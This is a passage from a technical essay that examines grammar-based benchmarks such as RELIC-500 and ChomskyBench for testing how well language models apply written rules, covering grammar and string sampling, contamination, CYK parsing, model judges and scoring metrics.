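| Hard | Hard | 88.9 | 65.6 | 15.2 |
| Original | Hard | 77.2 | 23.4 | 2.0 |
| Hard | Original | 66.8 | 11.0 | 3.8 |

In the last row, the model trained on Hard RegSet reached 90% accuracy on only 11.0% of the original expressions, which should have been easy if it had learned what the operators mean. Finlayson and colleagues conclude that even the score of 65.6 is not good evidence that the model understood regular expressions.

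Difficulty also depends partly on a model's training. For the model trained on Hard RegSet, the original set was harder. A current model working zero-shot has not been trained on RegSet, so quite different expressions may be difficult for it. Finlayson and colleagues acknowledge that much larger models might behave differently and that their conjectures about ordinary instructions are untested. In 2022, rewording the expressions to look more like natural language did not raise GPT-3's performance above chance.

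### Different rules for the same language

RegSet contains only one expression per language, so it can't show whether the wording of the rules matters. Finlayson and colleagues treat the number of operators as a property of the expression, but they always chose an expression with as few operators as possible, so in RegSet the language determines the number. Isolating the effect of wording would require testing the same strings with two expressions for one language, such as a\* and aa\*|(aa)\*, which both mean "any number of a's".

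Wording can make a very large difference to length. The expression a\*|b, with two operators, describes the string b and all strings without a b. Every other string has at least two letters, one of which is a b. To describe those, Finlayson and colleagues write

```
(a|b)*((b(a|b))|((a|b)b))(a|b)*
```

which has eleven operators. *On the computational complexity of JavaScript regex matching* (2026) cites earlier results that describing a complement can make an expression exponentially longer. Handbook authors run into the same thing: "everyone except contractors may apply" is much shorter than a list of everyone who may. *On the Hardness of Learning Regular Expressions* (2025) argues that research on learning from examples should pay more attention to such differences. People usually specify everyday patterns with short expressions and not with automata, so the length of the expression is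 a natural measure of how much there is to learn.

The arrangement of rules can also matter when their number stays the same. *The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning* (2025) tested Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash on running two automata with 80 transition rules each. One had 2 states and 40 actions, and the other had 40 states and 2 actions. Both models did significantly better on the automaton with 40 states, even though guessing the final state works half the time with 2 states and hardly ever with 40.

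The researchers attribute this to the number of similar rules the model must choose from. In the two-state automaton, it has to pick the right rule from forty very similar ones that start from the same state, while in the other automaton it chooses between two. They didn't test this explanation separately, and the two automata are different machines, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of wording. Still, the result suggests that grammar size is an incomplete measure of difficulty. A context-free grammar with forty rules for one nonterminal might be much harder to apply than one with two rules for each of twenty nonterminals. A handbook with forty clauses that differ in one condition could be hard to apply for the same reason.

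### ChomskyBench and the class of language

Researchers can change the class of language in small steps or large ones. *MLRegTest* (2023), a benchmark for models that learn from examples, sorts 1,800 regular languages into 16 classes by the long-distance dependencies a model must detect. *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (Dong, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) covers the whole hierarchy, from regular languages to the broadest class, the recursively enumerable languages.

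The ChomskyBench benchmark has 115 tasks, about 15% of them from textbooks and the rest new. The tasks involve recognition and generation, and some require the model to simulate a machine step by step. One team wrote the tasks while another independently wrote programs to check the answers, and they kept a task only if the two agreed. Most tasks have several parts. Accuracy counts a task as correct only if every part is right, while the pass ratio gives credit for each correct part.

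Dong and colleagues tested twelve models, all from 2025 or earlier. They split the context-free tasks into deterministic ones, where a machine with a stack never has to choose between moves, and nondeterministic ones, where it may have to. The table gives accuracy in percent for five of the models, followed by averages over all twelve:

| | Regular | Deterministic context-free | Nondeterministic context-free | Context-sensitive | Recursively enumerable |
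|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 33.3 | 20.7 | 28.6 | 25.0 | 21.7 |
| GPT-5 | 25.0 | 6.9 | 19.0 | 21.4 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.3 | 20.7 | 23.8 | 7.1 | 13.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 41.7 | 20.7 | 19.0 | 14.3 | 13.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 5.8 | 18.3 | 21.9 | 9.1 | 9.5 |
| Average accuracy | 22 | 13 | 16 | 10 | 11 |
| Average pass ratio | 45 | 46 | 44 | 37 | 39 |

o3 and GPT-5 did worst on deterministic context-free tasks, and DeepSeek V3.1 did worst on regular ones. These results don't fit the sharp, monotonic decline from regular languages upwards that Dong and colleagues describe. Judging by the scores, each level has only 21 to 29 tasks, so one task changes a score by three to five percentage points.

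Regular tasks have the highest average accuracy, but their average pass ratio is level with that of both kinds of context-free task. Their advantage therefore depends on the all-or-nothing marking used for accuracy, and might only mean that they have fewer parts. The drop from context-free to context-sensitive tasks is better supported because it appears on both measures.

The published average accuracies also have an arithmetic problem. The average for o3 is given as 27.8%, which is 32 correct answers out of 115. But the scores for the separate levels only make sense if there are 125 tasks, which would make the average 25.6%. The other models' averages that can be recomputed this way are too high by the same proportion.

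An example task that Dong and colleagues print has a more worrying problem. The model is given a machine meant to recognise even-length palindromes and must run it on the string "abba", then report the number of steps, the final state and the marks left on the tape. The rules give two different moves for reading an a in state q1, and no move for reading Z or W, which the machine itself writes. Anyone who follows the rules literally gets stuck before the machine accepts "abba". The checking program relies on further code to choose between moves, with the comment "context will determine which applies". If other tasks have similar gaps, some of the low scores are due to flawed questions.

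The models were also slow. Ordinary programs solved the tasks in under a millisecond, while o3 averaged 21 seconds on regular tasks and 77 seconds on context-sensitive ones. When Dong and colleagues let DeepSeek V3.1 try each task 32 times, it solved 39.1% of tasks at least once, compared with 12.5% for a single attempt. They estimate that reaching 90% this way would take more than 10,000 attempts per task, and someone would still have to pick out the correct answer. Even with 32 attempts, DeepSeek V3.1 solved only 13.6% of the regular tasks, compared with 64.7% of the nondeterministic context-free ones.

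### Whether a higher class means a harder task

The hierarchy classifies whole languages, so a language's class is a much weaker guide to the difficulty of the particular strings used in a test. The language aⁿbⁿcⁿ is context-sensitive, but it is easy to see that aabbcc belongs to it. Matching the brackets in (()) is a context-free task that takes a few steps. Deciding whether a string of 400 letters has an even number of a's is a regular task, but it takes 400 steps, and a single mistake gives the wrong answer.

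Tasks higher in the hierarchy often have longer strings, so Dong and colleagues used overlapping ranges of length at every level. They report that accuracy falls more steeply between levels than with length inside a level. This helps to separate the effect of level from that of length, but tasks at different levels may still differ in how many parts and rules they have.

The difficulty of a grammar task depends as much on the question asked as on the language. For regular languages, a program can decide whether a string matches a regular expression in time proportional to the string's length. Deciding whether two regular expressions describe the same language is PSPACE-complete, which means that it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and no fast general method is known. Finding the shortest equivalent expression is also PSPACE-complete, and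 *A Regex Minimization Benchmark* (Jin, Hahn and Han, 2026) tests language models on this task for that reason.

When a grammar task is used as a proxy for instruction following, varying the number of rules and the length of the string within one class of grammar is easier to interpret than moving between classes. Adding rules is like lengthening a handbook, and lengthening the string is like giving the model a longer document to check, but switching to a context-sensitive grammar has no obvious counterpart in a handbook.

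None of these settings accounts for how familiar a task is. In *Beyond Memorization*, Shelat, Raval and colleagues asked models to construct automata for regular languages. The models solved 84% to 90% of the problems from public sources, but their accuracy dropped sharply on newly made ones.

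## Generating new grammars and test strings

Premise 3 of the argument is that a program can sample new grammars and strings for every test, so models cannot have memorised the answers. Petty and colleagues released a program that does this, along with RELIC-500, a fixed set of questions they made with it. How well the premise holds depends on how the program picks its rules and strings.

### Sampling the rules

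The generator uses two forms of rule. A lexical rule replaces a nonterminal with one terminal, like C → t43 in the running example. A nonlexical rule replaces a nonterminal with two nonterminals, like S → A B. Petty and colleagues follow earlier work by Alexander Clark and build a grammar in five steps:

1. Choose four numbers: how many terminals, nonterminals, lexical rules and nonlexical rules to start with.
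2. Name the terminals t1, t2 and so on, name the nonterminals NT1, NT2 and so on, and add a start symbol S.
3. Draw the lexical rules at random from all possible rules of the form NTa → tb.
4. Draw the nonlexical rules at random from all possible rules of the form X → NTb NTc, where X is S or any other nonterminal.
5. Delete the rules that cannot take part in any finished derivation.

Suppose the generator starts with two terminals and three nonterminals besides S, and draws these seven rules:

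```
S   -> NT1 NT2        NT1 -> t1
NT2 -> NT1 NT2        NT2 -> t1
NT1 -> NT3 NT1        NT2 -> t2
NT3 -> NT3 NT2
```

The only rule for NT3 produces another NT3, so a derivation that contains NT3 never ends. The last step deletes both rules that contain NT3 and leaves five. Each string in the resulting language is one or more t1s followed by a t1 or t2, so there are exactly two strings of each length from two up.

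This trimming can leave a grammar with fewer symbols and rules than the generator started with. Petty and colleagues therefore measure all four numbers afterwards, and define grammar size as the total number of lexical and nonlexical rules that remain.

RELIC-500 contains 200 grammars, selected from about 1,000 generated ones so that the numbers of terminals, nonterminals, lexical rules and nonlexical rules were as weakly correlated as possible. Each of these numbers was below 500 in every grammar. If grammars with more nonlexical rules also tended to have more terminals, it would be hard to tell which of the two lowered a model's score. In the final set, the number of nonlexical rules has almost no correlation with the number of terminals (0.00) or lexical rules (−0.01). The number of terminals is still correlated with the number of lexical rules (0.54), and the number of nonterminals with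 the number of nonlexical rules (0.31).

The larger one is unavoidable because every terminal needs a lexical rule, so a grammar can't have more terminals than lexical rules. Petty and colleagues give the same explanation for nonterminals and nonlexical rules, but their example with t43 has three nonlexical rules and six nonterminals besides S. Each nonlexical rule can introduce two new nonterminals, so a grammar can have up to twice as many nonterminals, besides S, as nonlexical rules.

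### Sampling the strings

To draw positive strings, Petty and colleagues make the grammar probabilistic, with all the rules for a nonterminal equally likely. The program starts from S and picks rules at random until only terminals are left. In the small grammar above, NT2 has three rules, each with a probability of 1/3. Two of them end the derivation, so two thirds of the samples have just two tokens.

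To generate a negative string, the program fixes a length, draws each token uniformly at random from the grammar's terminals, and discards the string if a parser finds a derivation for it. The program aims for ten positive and ten negative strings of each length from 1 to 50, or 1,000 strings per grammar. Coverage is the share of these 1,000 that it obtains.

Some grammars can't reach 100% coverage. The small grammar has only 98 positive strings of up to 50 tokens, two for each length from 2 to 50. Because it has two terminals, it also has too few short negative strings, which leaves 480 negatives. Even a sampler that found all 578 strings would reach only 57.8% coverage.

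Most grammars in RELIC-500 have a coverage above 90%. Negative strings are easy to find, so nearly every grammar gets close to 50% from them alone. A coverage of 90% therefore means the program found about 400 of the 500 positive strings it was looking for.

### How many grammars there are

To argue that a model is very unlikely to have seen a sampled grammar before, Petty and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of possible grammars. With n nonterminals besides S and t terminals, there are at least

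2^(n³ + nt − 2n)

different grammars that need no trimming. The proof starts from a base grammar with 2n rules:

- S → NTi NT1, for every i from 1 to n;
- NTi → t1, for every i from 1 to n.

S can reach every nonterminal in the base grammar, and every nonterminal can become a terminal, so no rule is useless. Adding more rules doesn't change this. Each additional rule is optional, so k of them give 2^k grammars. Petty and colleagues calculate k by adding the n³ possible rules of the form NTa → NTb NTc to the nt possible lexical rules, then subtracting the 2n rules already in the base grammar.

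With n = t = 5, the exponent is 125 + 25 − 10 = 140, and 2¹⁴⁰ is about 1.4 × 10⁴². The bound could be higher, because half of the base rules begin with S, so they are not among the n³ + nt rules and don't need to be subtracted. The generator could also add more rules for S. Accounting for both gives an exponent of n³ + n² + nt − 2n, which is 165 for n = t = 5.

Many of these grammars differ only in the names of their symbols. Swapping NT2 and NT3 throughout a grammar changes the text of the prompt but not the problem. Five nonterminals can exchange names in 5! = 120 ways, and so can five terminals, so each grammar has at most 120 × 120 = 14,400 versions, including itself. Dividing 1.4 × 10⁴² by 14,400 still leaves about 10³⁸ grammars that differ in more than their symbol names.

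A more serious problem with this count is that different grammars can generate nearly the same language. A typical grammar includes about 70 of the 140 optional rules. With so many rules for five nonterminals, it accepts nearly every string longer than a few tokens, so most of the 10³⁸ grammars would make almost identical and very easy tests.

RELIC's grammars use a far smaller share of the possible rules, and the number of possible grammars is also enormous. With 100 nonterminals besides S, there are 101 × 100 × 100 = 1,010,000 possible nonlexical rules, and more than 10^1,186 ways to choose 300 of them before trimming. Dividing by the 100! ways to rename the nonterminals still leaves more than 10^1,000 sets of rules.

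This rules out contamination for a newly sampled grammar, but not for RELIC-500, which has been public since 2025. A developer could include its questions in training data, deliberately or by accident. In the first version of their paper, Petty and colleagues suggest detecting this by generating a new set with the same settings and checking whether the model does as well on it as on the public one.

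### Strings of the wrong length

The program chooses the length of a negative string in advance, but the length of a positive string depends on which rules the program happens to pick. As a result, the two kinds of string have different length distributions.

In the small grammar, each additional token requires NT2 → NT1 NT2, which has probability 1/3. Only about one sample in 4.8 million has more than 15 tokens, so the program would find almost no positive strings longer than that, although the language contains two of every length. The negatives would still cover all lengths up to 50. A model could therefore get nearly all the positives and 73% of the negatives right by answering "Yes" to every string of up to 15 tokens and "No" to the rest. It would score about 86% even on Petty and colleagues' measure of accuracy, which gives positives and negatives equal weight.

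RELIC leaves the string lengths uneven because the lengths a grammar tends to produce are a property of the grammar, and a model has to work them out from the rules before it can justifiably use them. This is reasonable for a model that sees RELIC for the first time, but a model trained on many questions from the generator could learn which lengths are usually positive. The problem is much smaller for most of RELIC-500, since a grammar with high coverage has positive strings of most lengths.

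Under the published procedure, the correct answer for a one-token string is always "No". The generator draws lexical rules only for NT1, NT2 and so on, never for S, so every derivation must begin with a rule that replaces S with two nonterminals. Each of these produces at least one token, because no rule produces the empty string. Every positive string therefore has at least two tokens.

This also means that no grammar can have coverage above 99%, because ten of the 1,000 strings the program looks for don't exist. Petty and colleagues' sample prompt asks about a one-token string, "t64". A model can answer it by noticing that S has no rule that produces a single terminal, without looking at the hundreds of other rules. But a small DeepSeek model got a question of this kind wrong. It found a rule that produces the token and answered "Yes" without checking whether S could produce the token by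 itself.

One-token strings make up at most about 1% of RELIC-500, so they hardly affect the overall scores. But accuracy on these strings measures only how often a model answers "No".

Other generators have had worse faults. In *Reasoning Core*, Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler (2026) audited collections of generated reasoning problems and confirmed significant defects in 13 of the 105 tasks in one collection, Reasoning Gym. One of Reasoning Gym's scoring programs gave full marks to any non-empty answer.

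### Negatives that are too easy

A random string of tokens usually breaks a grammar's rules in many places, and a model only has to find one of them to reject the string. The running example with t43 has four terminals, so there are 256 possible strings of four tokens, and all except "t43 t51 t66 t72" are negative. Checking only whether a string begins with t43 rejects 75% of the negatives. Checking whether it begins with "t43 t51" rejects 94%, although this ignores half of the string and three of the seven rules.

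These checks require reading some of the rules, but others require reading none. Petty and colleagues print a response in which the DeepSeek model wrongly rejected a positive string. In the model's copy, the string has 46 tokens and contains the sequence "t140 t102 t114 t190" twice. Grammars often produce repetitions because a derivation can use the same rules again, but random sampling rarely does. If the grammar had 100 terminals, only about one in 100,000 random strings of this length would repeat any sequence of four tokens. Someone who knew how RELIC makes its negatives could have guessed that the string was positive without seeing the grammar.

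Leaving examples out of the prompt makes such patterns harder to discover but doesn't remove them from the strings. Petty and colleagues acknowledge in the first version that a model might do better than chance by using statistical differences between positive and negative strings. In the journal version, they call random negatives the "easier class" and defend using them on the grounds that models did badly anyway. This defense is reasonable for low scores, since a model that fails on easy negatives would probably fail on harder ones too. But a high score on RELIC-500 would be much weaker evidence that a model had applied the whole grammar.

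Their code can also make adversarial negatives by minimally editing positive strings. They recommend these for testing more advanced models, but don't use them for any of the scores they report. In the running example, replacing one token of the positive string can give twelve different negatives. Checking the first token catches only three of them, or 25%, compared with 75% of the random negatives.

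An edit can also produce an invalid string that looks correct locally. Deleting the last bracket from (()()) leaves (()(), which starts with an opening bracket, ends with a closing one, and contains only neighbouring pairs that also occur in valid strings. A reader has to match up the brackets to see that one is missing. The program still has to check every edited string with a parser, because some edits produce another positive string.

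### Fixing the length first

In *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024) deal with both problems. To generate a positive string from a regular language, they draw a length that the language allows, then draw a string of that length. Half of their proposed negatives are random strings, and the rest are positive strings with random insertions, deletions and replacements, usually only a few. They discard any proposed negative that belongs to the language.

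One can fix the length for a grammar of RELIC's form too. Let P(A, ℓ) be the probability that a nonterminal A produces exactly ℓ tokens. P(A, 1) is the total probability of A's lexical rules. For longer strings, one adds up the probabilities of all the ways to divide the tokens between the two nonterminals that replace A:

P(A, ℓ) = Σ p(A → B C) × [P(B, 1) P(C, ℓ−1) + P(B, 2) P(C, ℓ−2) + … + P(B, ℓ−1) P(C, 1)]

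Here the sum is over all the nonlexical rules for A, and p(A → B C) is the probability of the rule. The sampler uses these values to choose only rules that can still lead to the required length. In the small grammar, the probability that ordinary sampling produces a string of 50 tokens is about 8 × 10⁻²⁴. A sampler that fixes the length at 50 produces one on its first attempt, by using NT2 → NT1 NT2 48 times and then choosing t1 or t2.

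The experiments in *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* (2026) also fix the length first when generating strings for context-free languages, and they mix random and edited negatives. One language consists of logical formulas that evaluate to true, and its negatives are well-formed formulas that evaluate to false. A model can't reject these for a misplaced bracket, so it has to evaluate them. The equivalent for a handbook would be a letter with the right layout that grants something the rules forbid.

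Edited negatives are harder to classify. Butoi and colleagues trained small neural networks to recognise 18 languages. For two of these, they examined how a transformer's errors varied with the number of edits between a negative string and the nearest positive one. The transformer did worst on strings one or two edits away, even though many of its training examples were of this kind.

*MLRegTest* uses a stricter design. Its test sets consist of pairs of strings that differ by one edit, and only one string in each pair belongs to the language. The networks tested generally did worse on these pairs than on random strings, and *MLRegTest* warns that random test strings can mislead researchers into believing that a network has learned the right rule. Ghosh and colleagues used both edited and random strings, and gave the random ones the same distribution of lengths as strings in the language.

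The models that Ghosh and colleagues tested learned only from valid strings. The other networks learned from strings labelled positive or negative, which gave them many chances to pick up on superficial differences between the two. A model that has only the grammar in its prompt has fewer such chances, so the advantage of random negatives over edited ones may be smaller for RELIC.

### New instances and new skills

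Even with perfect sampling, a new grammar is only a new instance of a familiar kind of problem. Petty and colleagues concede that models' training data quite possibly included context-free recognition and its solutions.

Developers can also train models on the output of public generators. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) released more than 100 generators for testing and training, and advertises "virtually infinite training data". *Reasoning Core* (Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo, 2025) released a similar library for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for correct answers. The library includes context-free parsing problems, which use grammars generated by another grammar. A second paper called *Reasoning Core* (Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo, 2026) describes a released dataset of about five billion tokens for the earliest stage of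 training. The dataset draws on a wider set of tasks, including parsing with arbitrary context-free grammars.

Petty and colleagues say that their data is "immune to benchmark contamination" because every instance is new. This is roughly true if contamination means that the test items, or close copies of them, were in the training data. But a model that has been trained on a million random grammars is no longer working zero-shot on the next one, even if that grammar is new to it. Its score shows how well it learned to parse, which is rather different from what they set out to measure.

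Such training may still teach something more general. Sileo and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model on ordinary text and instruction data, a fifth of which they replaced with problems from 50 generators, including one for parsing. The model's score on DROP, a reading comprehension test, rose from 33.1 to 41.7, but its score on LogiQA, a logical reasoning test, rose by only about one point. The experiment doesn't show how much of this came from parsing, and neither test measures how well a model follows a long specification. Petty and colleagues found that fine-tuning two small models on RELIC's questions didn't improve their performance on RELIC, but this is little evidence of what a large developer could achieve with far more data.

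### Public and new automaton problems

In a January 2026 study, Shelat and colleagues tested whether models construct finite automata about as well for new problems as for published ones, as they would if knowing the method were enough. They gave three models descriptions of regular languages, in English or as regular expressions, and asked for an automaton that recognises each language.

They first asked 50 questions about the theory, and all three models answered every one correctly. They then used 90 construction problems whose solutions were available online, and 180 new ones. They wrote 60 of the new problems by hand, combining conditions that textbooks rarely put together. For the other 120, they generated random automata with five to eight states and derived regular expressions from them with Arden's theorem. The theorem states that if R = Q | RP, and P does not match the empty string,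 then R = QP\*. Applying it to one state after another eventually gives an expression for the whole automaton, such as this one:

```
b*a(a|ba)*bb(a|b)* | b*bb*a(a|b)*
```

Shelat and colleagues also searched textbooks, websites and code repositories to check that the new problems were not already there. The models' accuracy in percent, without worked examples, was:

| Model | Published problems | New problems | Drop in points |
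|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 84.2 | 20.7 | 63.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.0 | 29.3 | 55.7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 89.5 | 59.1 | 30.4 |

None of these percentages corresponds to a whole number of problems out of 90 or 180, so they must be averages over several runs or come from different totals. The drops are large enough that this probably doesn't matter much.

Shelat and colleagues conclude that success on such tasks mostly reflects memorisation, but the new problems also look harder. The published ones include standard exercises such as "ends with ab" or "an even number of a's", while 74 of the 180 new ones are in the hardest category, with at least five interacting conditions or an automaton of at least 13 states. In their main example, all three models could handle strings whose third-to-last letter is a, but failed when the a had to be fourth from the end and bb could not appear before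 any a. Besides being new, the second problem requires remembering one more letter and obeying an additional condition.

Accuracy also depended on the prompt. Telling Gemini to try four standard construction methods raised its accuracy on the new problems from 29.3% to 54.0%. The problems were equally new under both prompts, so part of the original drop must have come from how the model approached them. A fairer test of memorisation would compare published and new problems with the same number of states and conditions.

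The study is still useful for judging RELIC because it suggests that a test with new instances can reveal failures that published problems miss. Models that answered every theory question correctly failed on many new constructions, so having the method in the training data does not guarantee that a model can carry it out. However, Shelat and colleagues warn against extending their results to context-free grammars, and building an automaton is a different task from checking a string.

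RELIC requires no new method, but that may not matter for instruction following, because people who give a model a handbook want it to apply the rules and would be happy for it to do so in a familiar way. However, one parsing procedure works for every grammar RELIC's generator can produce, and handbooks have no such shared procedure. Sampling more grammars therefore doesn't make RELIC a better test of whether a model can follow a handbook. A researcher would also have to change the kind of rules, preferably to a kind with no public generator.

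## Checking answers with a parser

A researcher who samples new questions also needs the correct answers, which a parser can provide exactly (premise 4). RELIC's generator needs a parser only for its negative strings, because it derives each positive string from the grammar. Petty and colleagues don't name the parser they used, but any correct parser gives the same labels.

### The CYK algorithm

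One of the simplest general methods is the Cocke-Younger-Kasami (CYK) algorithm, named after three of the people who discovered it independently. It works on grammars in Chomsky normal form, in which every rule has the form A → B C or A → t. RELIC's grammars already have this form, but most others must be converted first. For example, Jurafsky and Martin split a rule like A → B C D into two rules by adding a new nonterminal, which leaves the language unchanged.

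For every span (a run of consecutive tokens), the algorithm works out which nonterminals can produce it. For a single token t, it looks up the rules of the form A → t. For a longer span, it tries every way of splitting the span into two parts. If B can produce the left part, C can produce the right part, and the grammar contains A → B C, then A can produce the whole span. The algorithm handles short spans first, so it already has the results for both parts. The string is in the language if S can produce the whole string.

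For the running example, "t43 t51 t66 t72", the completed table is:

```
length 4    S
length 3    -     -
length 2    A     -     B
length 1    C     D     E     F
           t43   t51   t66   t72
```

Each entry stands above the first token of its span, and a dash means that no nonterminal can produce the span. The A covers "t43 t51" because C produces t43, D produces t51, and the grammar contains A → C D. The B covers "t66 t72" in the same way. No rule combines D with E, so the span "t51 t66" gets a dash. Both spans of length three also get dashes. Splitting the whole string in the middle gives A on the left and B on the right, so S → A B applies and the answer is "Yes".

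Swapping the first two tokens changes the table to:

```
length 4    -
length 3    -     -
length 2    -     -     B
length 1    D     C     E     F
           t51   t43   t66   t72
```

The grammar has no rule that combines D with C in that order, so no symbol covers the first two tokens. The B on the right then has no A to combine with, and the answer is "No". The algorithm tries every split of every span, so the empty top entry proves that no derivation exists.

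The algorithm also catches errors that are invisible locally, such as the missing last bracket in (()(). Harvey Mudd College's *The CYK Algorithm* gives these rules for non-empty sequences of matched brackets:

```
S -> L T      S -> S S      S -> L R
T -> S R      L -> (        R -> )
```

For `(()()`, the algorithm finds that S can produce the last four brackets, `()()`. That leaves an L in front, and no rule combines L with S, so the algorithm rejects the string. If the missing closing bracket is added to make `(()())`, T can produce everything after the first bracket, and the rule S → L T produces the whole string.

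*A formalisation of the Cocke-Younger-Kasami algorithm* (Bortin, 2025) gives a computer-checked proof that an implementation of CYK answers "Yes" exactly when the grammar generates the string. Anyone can check the labels in a grammar test by running that implementation on the same strings.

### The cost of a label

To count the work, note that each combination of a span and a split consists of three positions: where the span starts, where it splits and where it ends. A string of ℓ tokens has ℓ + 1 possible positions, counting both ends, so the number of combinations is

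(ℓ + 1) × ℓ × (ℓ − 1) / 6 = (ℓ³ − ℓ) / 6

The algorithm tests each combination against every binary rule (a rule of the form A → B C). The running example has four tokens and three binary rules, which gives 10 × 3 = 30 tests. With 50 tokens and 500 binary rules, about the largest case in RELIC-500, there are 20,825 × 500, or about 10.4 million tests. Looking up the single tokens adds at most 25,000 if the grammar also has 500 lexical rules. An ordinary computer can do this in a fraction of a second.

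The work stays this small because the algorithm stores the result for each span and reuses it. There are about 5 × 10²⁶ different binary trees over 50 tokens, so trying them one at a time would be hopeless. Doubling the number of rules only doubles the number of tests, while doubling the length of the string multiplies it by about eight. (Petty and colleagues also use this growth to predict how much reasoning a model should need.)

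Even if all 200 grammars in RELIC-500 had 500 binary rules and full coverage, checking every string would take about 540 billion tests, or nine minutes at a billion tests per second. By comparison, Petty and colleagues spent about $15,000 to get answers from OpenAI's models.

### Model judges and handwritten checks

Most written specifications have no parser, so researchers often ask another language model to judge whether a response complies, or write a checking program for each task. *OpenComputer* (2026), a test of agents that operate desktop software, compared both methods with human verdicts on 120 completed tasks. The checking programs agreed with the humans on 113 tasks, and the model judge did so on 95. The programs read the file directly, whereas the judge worked from screenshots and the agent's record of its actions. The judge could therefore miss small errors, such as two values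 typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells.

Handwritten checks can be wrong too. In a separate trial on 450 simple tasks, *OpenComputer* reports 76 cases in which the checking program was at fault. The programmer has to translate an English instruction into code and may translate it badly. A parser avoids this problem because it applies the same rules that the model received.

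Model judges have particular trouble noticing violations. Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *IF-RewardBench*, tested 22 judges on whether responses followed each constraint in an instruction. They report F1 scores, which combine two measures. For violations, precision is the share of reported violations that are real, and recall is the share of real violations that the judge reports. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

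The best judge, Gemini 3 Pro, had an F1 of 0.909 for followed constraints and 0.681 for violated ones. About 75% of the constraints in the dataset were followed, so a judge that always answered "followed" would already score about 0.85 on followed constraints, though zero on violated ones. People scored 0.923 and 0.744, which suggests that some of the constraints are hard for anyone to judge. The judges also got worse as instructions contained more constraints, which is a problem for using them on a handbook.

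Judges can also be too strict. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often rejected correct code as failing its specification, and did so more often when the prompt asked them to explain their verdict and propose corrections. Because judges make errors in both directions, adding or subtracting a few points can't correct their scores.

A parser gives the same answer every time it checks a response, but a judge may not. In *MCJudgeBench*, Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026) measured how often a judge's verdict on a constraint changed when they repeated the same question five times, and how often it changed when they reworded the prompt or the response without affecting compliance. More accurate judges were not always more consistent. Letting judges reason first made them more accurate, but did not reliably make them more consistent.

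### Partial credit

Another approach is to measure how much a response overlaps with a correct answer. This can be useful because counting only perfect answers gives a near miss the same score as a complete failure. In *OpenComputer*, GPT-5.4 fully completed 68.3% of tasks but passed an average of 88.4% of the individual checks.

Overlap scores can also give credit to an answer that fails the task. In the translation example with paired grammars, the correct translation of "t43 t51 t66 t72" was "t51 t43 t66 t72". A model that just copies the source gets all four tokens right and two of them in the right place, but the second grammar rejects its answer. Later work on translation has measured how much such scores overstate performance.

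The standard score for parse trees has a similar weakness. Jurafsky and Martin explain that it counts a phrase as correct if it has the same start, end and label as a phrase in the reference tree. Their two trees for "I shot an elephant in my pajamas" have seven phrases each, not counting single-word categories and the inside of "in my pajamas", and they share five of the seven. A parser that returned the tree in which the elephant is wearing the pajamas would get an F1 of 0.71, even though that tree gives the sentence the wrong meaning.

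### What an exact label leaves unchecked

An exact label can only be used to check the final answer, which a model can get right by luck or bad reasoning. Petty and colleagues give an example in which a small DeepSeek model, given a string of 22 tokens, checked whether it contained t27. The model found that it did not and answered "No", which was correct. But t27 does not occur anywhere in the grammar, so any string containing it would have been invalid.

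Petty and colleagues had to use a model, GPT-5, to classify how models reached their answers, such as by applying the rules rigorously or relying on a heuristic. On 62 responses that the researchers also classified themselves, GPT-5 matched the majority of the human annotators 83% of the time, while o4-mini did so 68% of the time. They warn that GPT-5's classifications may be too generous, because responses it labeled as rule-based could still contain mistakes in individual steps.

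A stricter test could require the model to give a derivation with every "Yes". A program, rather than a judge, could then check that each step uses a rule from the grammar. Checking a "No" would take more work, since the model would have to rule out every derivation, for example by writing the whole CYK table.

Extracting the answer can also introduce errors. Petty and colleagues search each response for "Yes" or "No" with a text pattern, and record "unknown" if the model gives neither. They limited the DeepSeek model to 2,048 tokens per response and the two Gemma models to 4,096. A model that was reasoning correctly but reached the limit before answering would get no credit, and enough such cases could push its score below chance.

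### Balanced accuracy and macro F1

Even with perfect labels, plain accuracy can be misleading when one answer is more common than the other. The small grammar used earlier to illustrate sampling has 98 positive strings and 480 negative ones within the generator's limits. A model that always answered "No" would be right on 83% of these strings.

Petty and colleagues report class-balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on positive strings and the accuracy on negative strings. A model that always answers "No" gets 0% of the positives and 100% of the negatives right, so it scores 50%, as does a model that always answers "Yes".

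They also report macro F1, the average of the F1 for "Yes" and the F1 for "No". Suppose a test has equal numbers of positive and negative strings, and a model always answers "Yes". Its precision for "Yes" is 50% and its recall is 100%, so

F1 for "Yes" = 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 66.7%

It never answers "No", so its F1 for "No" is zero, and its macro F1 is 33.3%. Comparing the two measures shows whether a model favours one answer, as in these invented results for a test with equal numbers of each kind:

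| Behaviour | Positives correct | Negatives correct | Balanced accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "Yes" | 100% | 0% | 50% | 33.3% |
| Coin flips | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Leans towards "Yes" | 90% | 30% | 60% | 56.0% |
| No preference | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Unlike balanced accuracy, macro F1 depends on the mix of strings. On the small grammar, always answering "No" would give a macro F1 of about 45%.

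### Scores per specification

Both measures still don't necessarily show whether a model has followed any particular specification. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions about each of ten grammars. Model X gets every question right for six grammars and guesses on the other four, getting half right. Model Y gets 80 right for every grammar, so both models get 800 of the 1,000 questions right.

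| | Average accuracy | Grammars with at least 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 80% | 6 of 10 |
| Model Y | 80% | 0 of 10 |

If the grammars were handbooks, Model X would judge documents reliably with six of them, but a user would have to find out which six. Model Y would misjudge one document in five with any of the handbooks.

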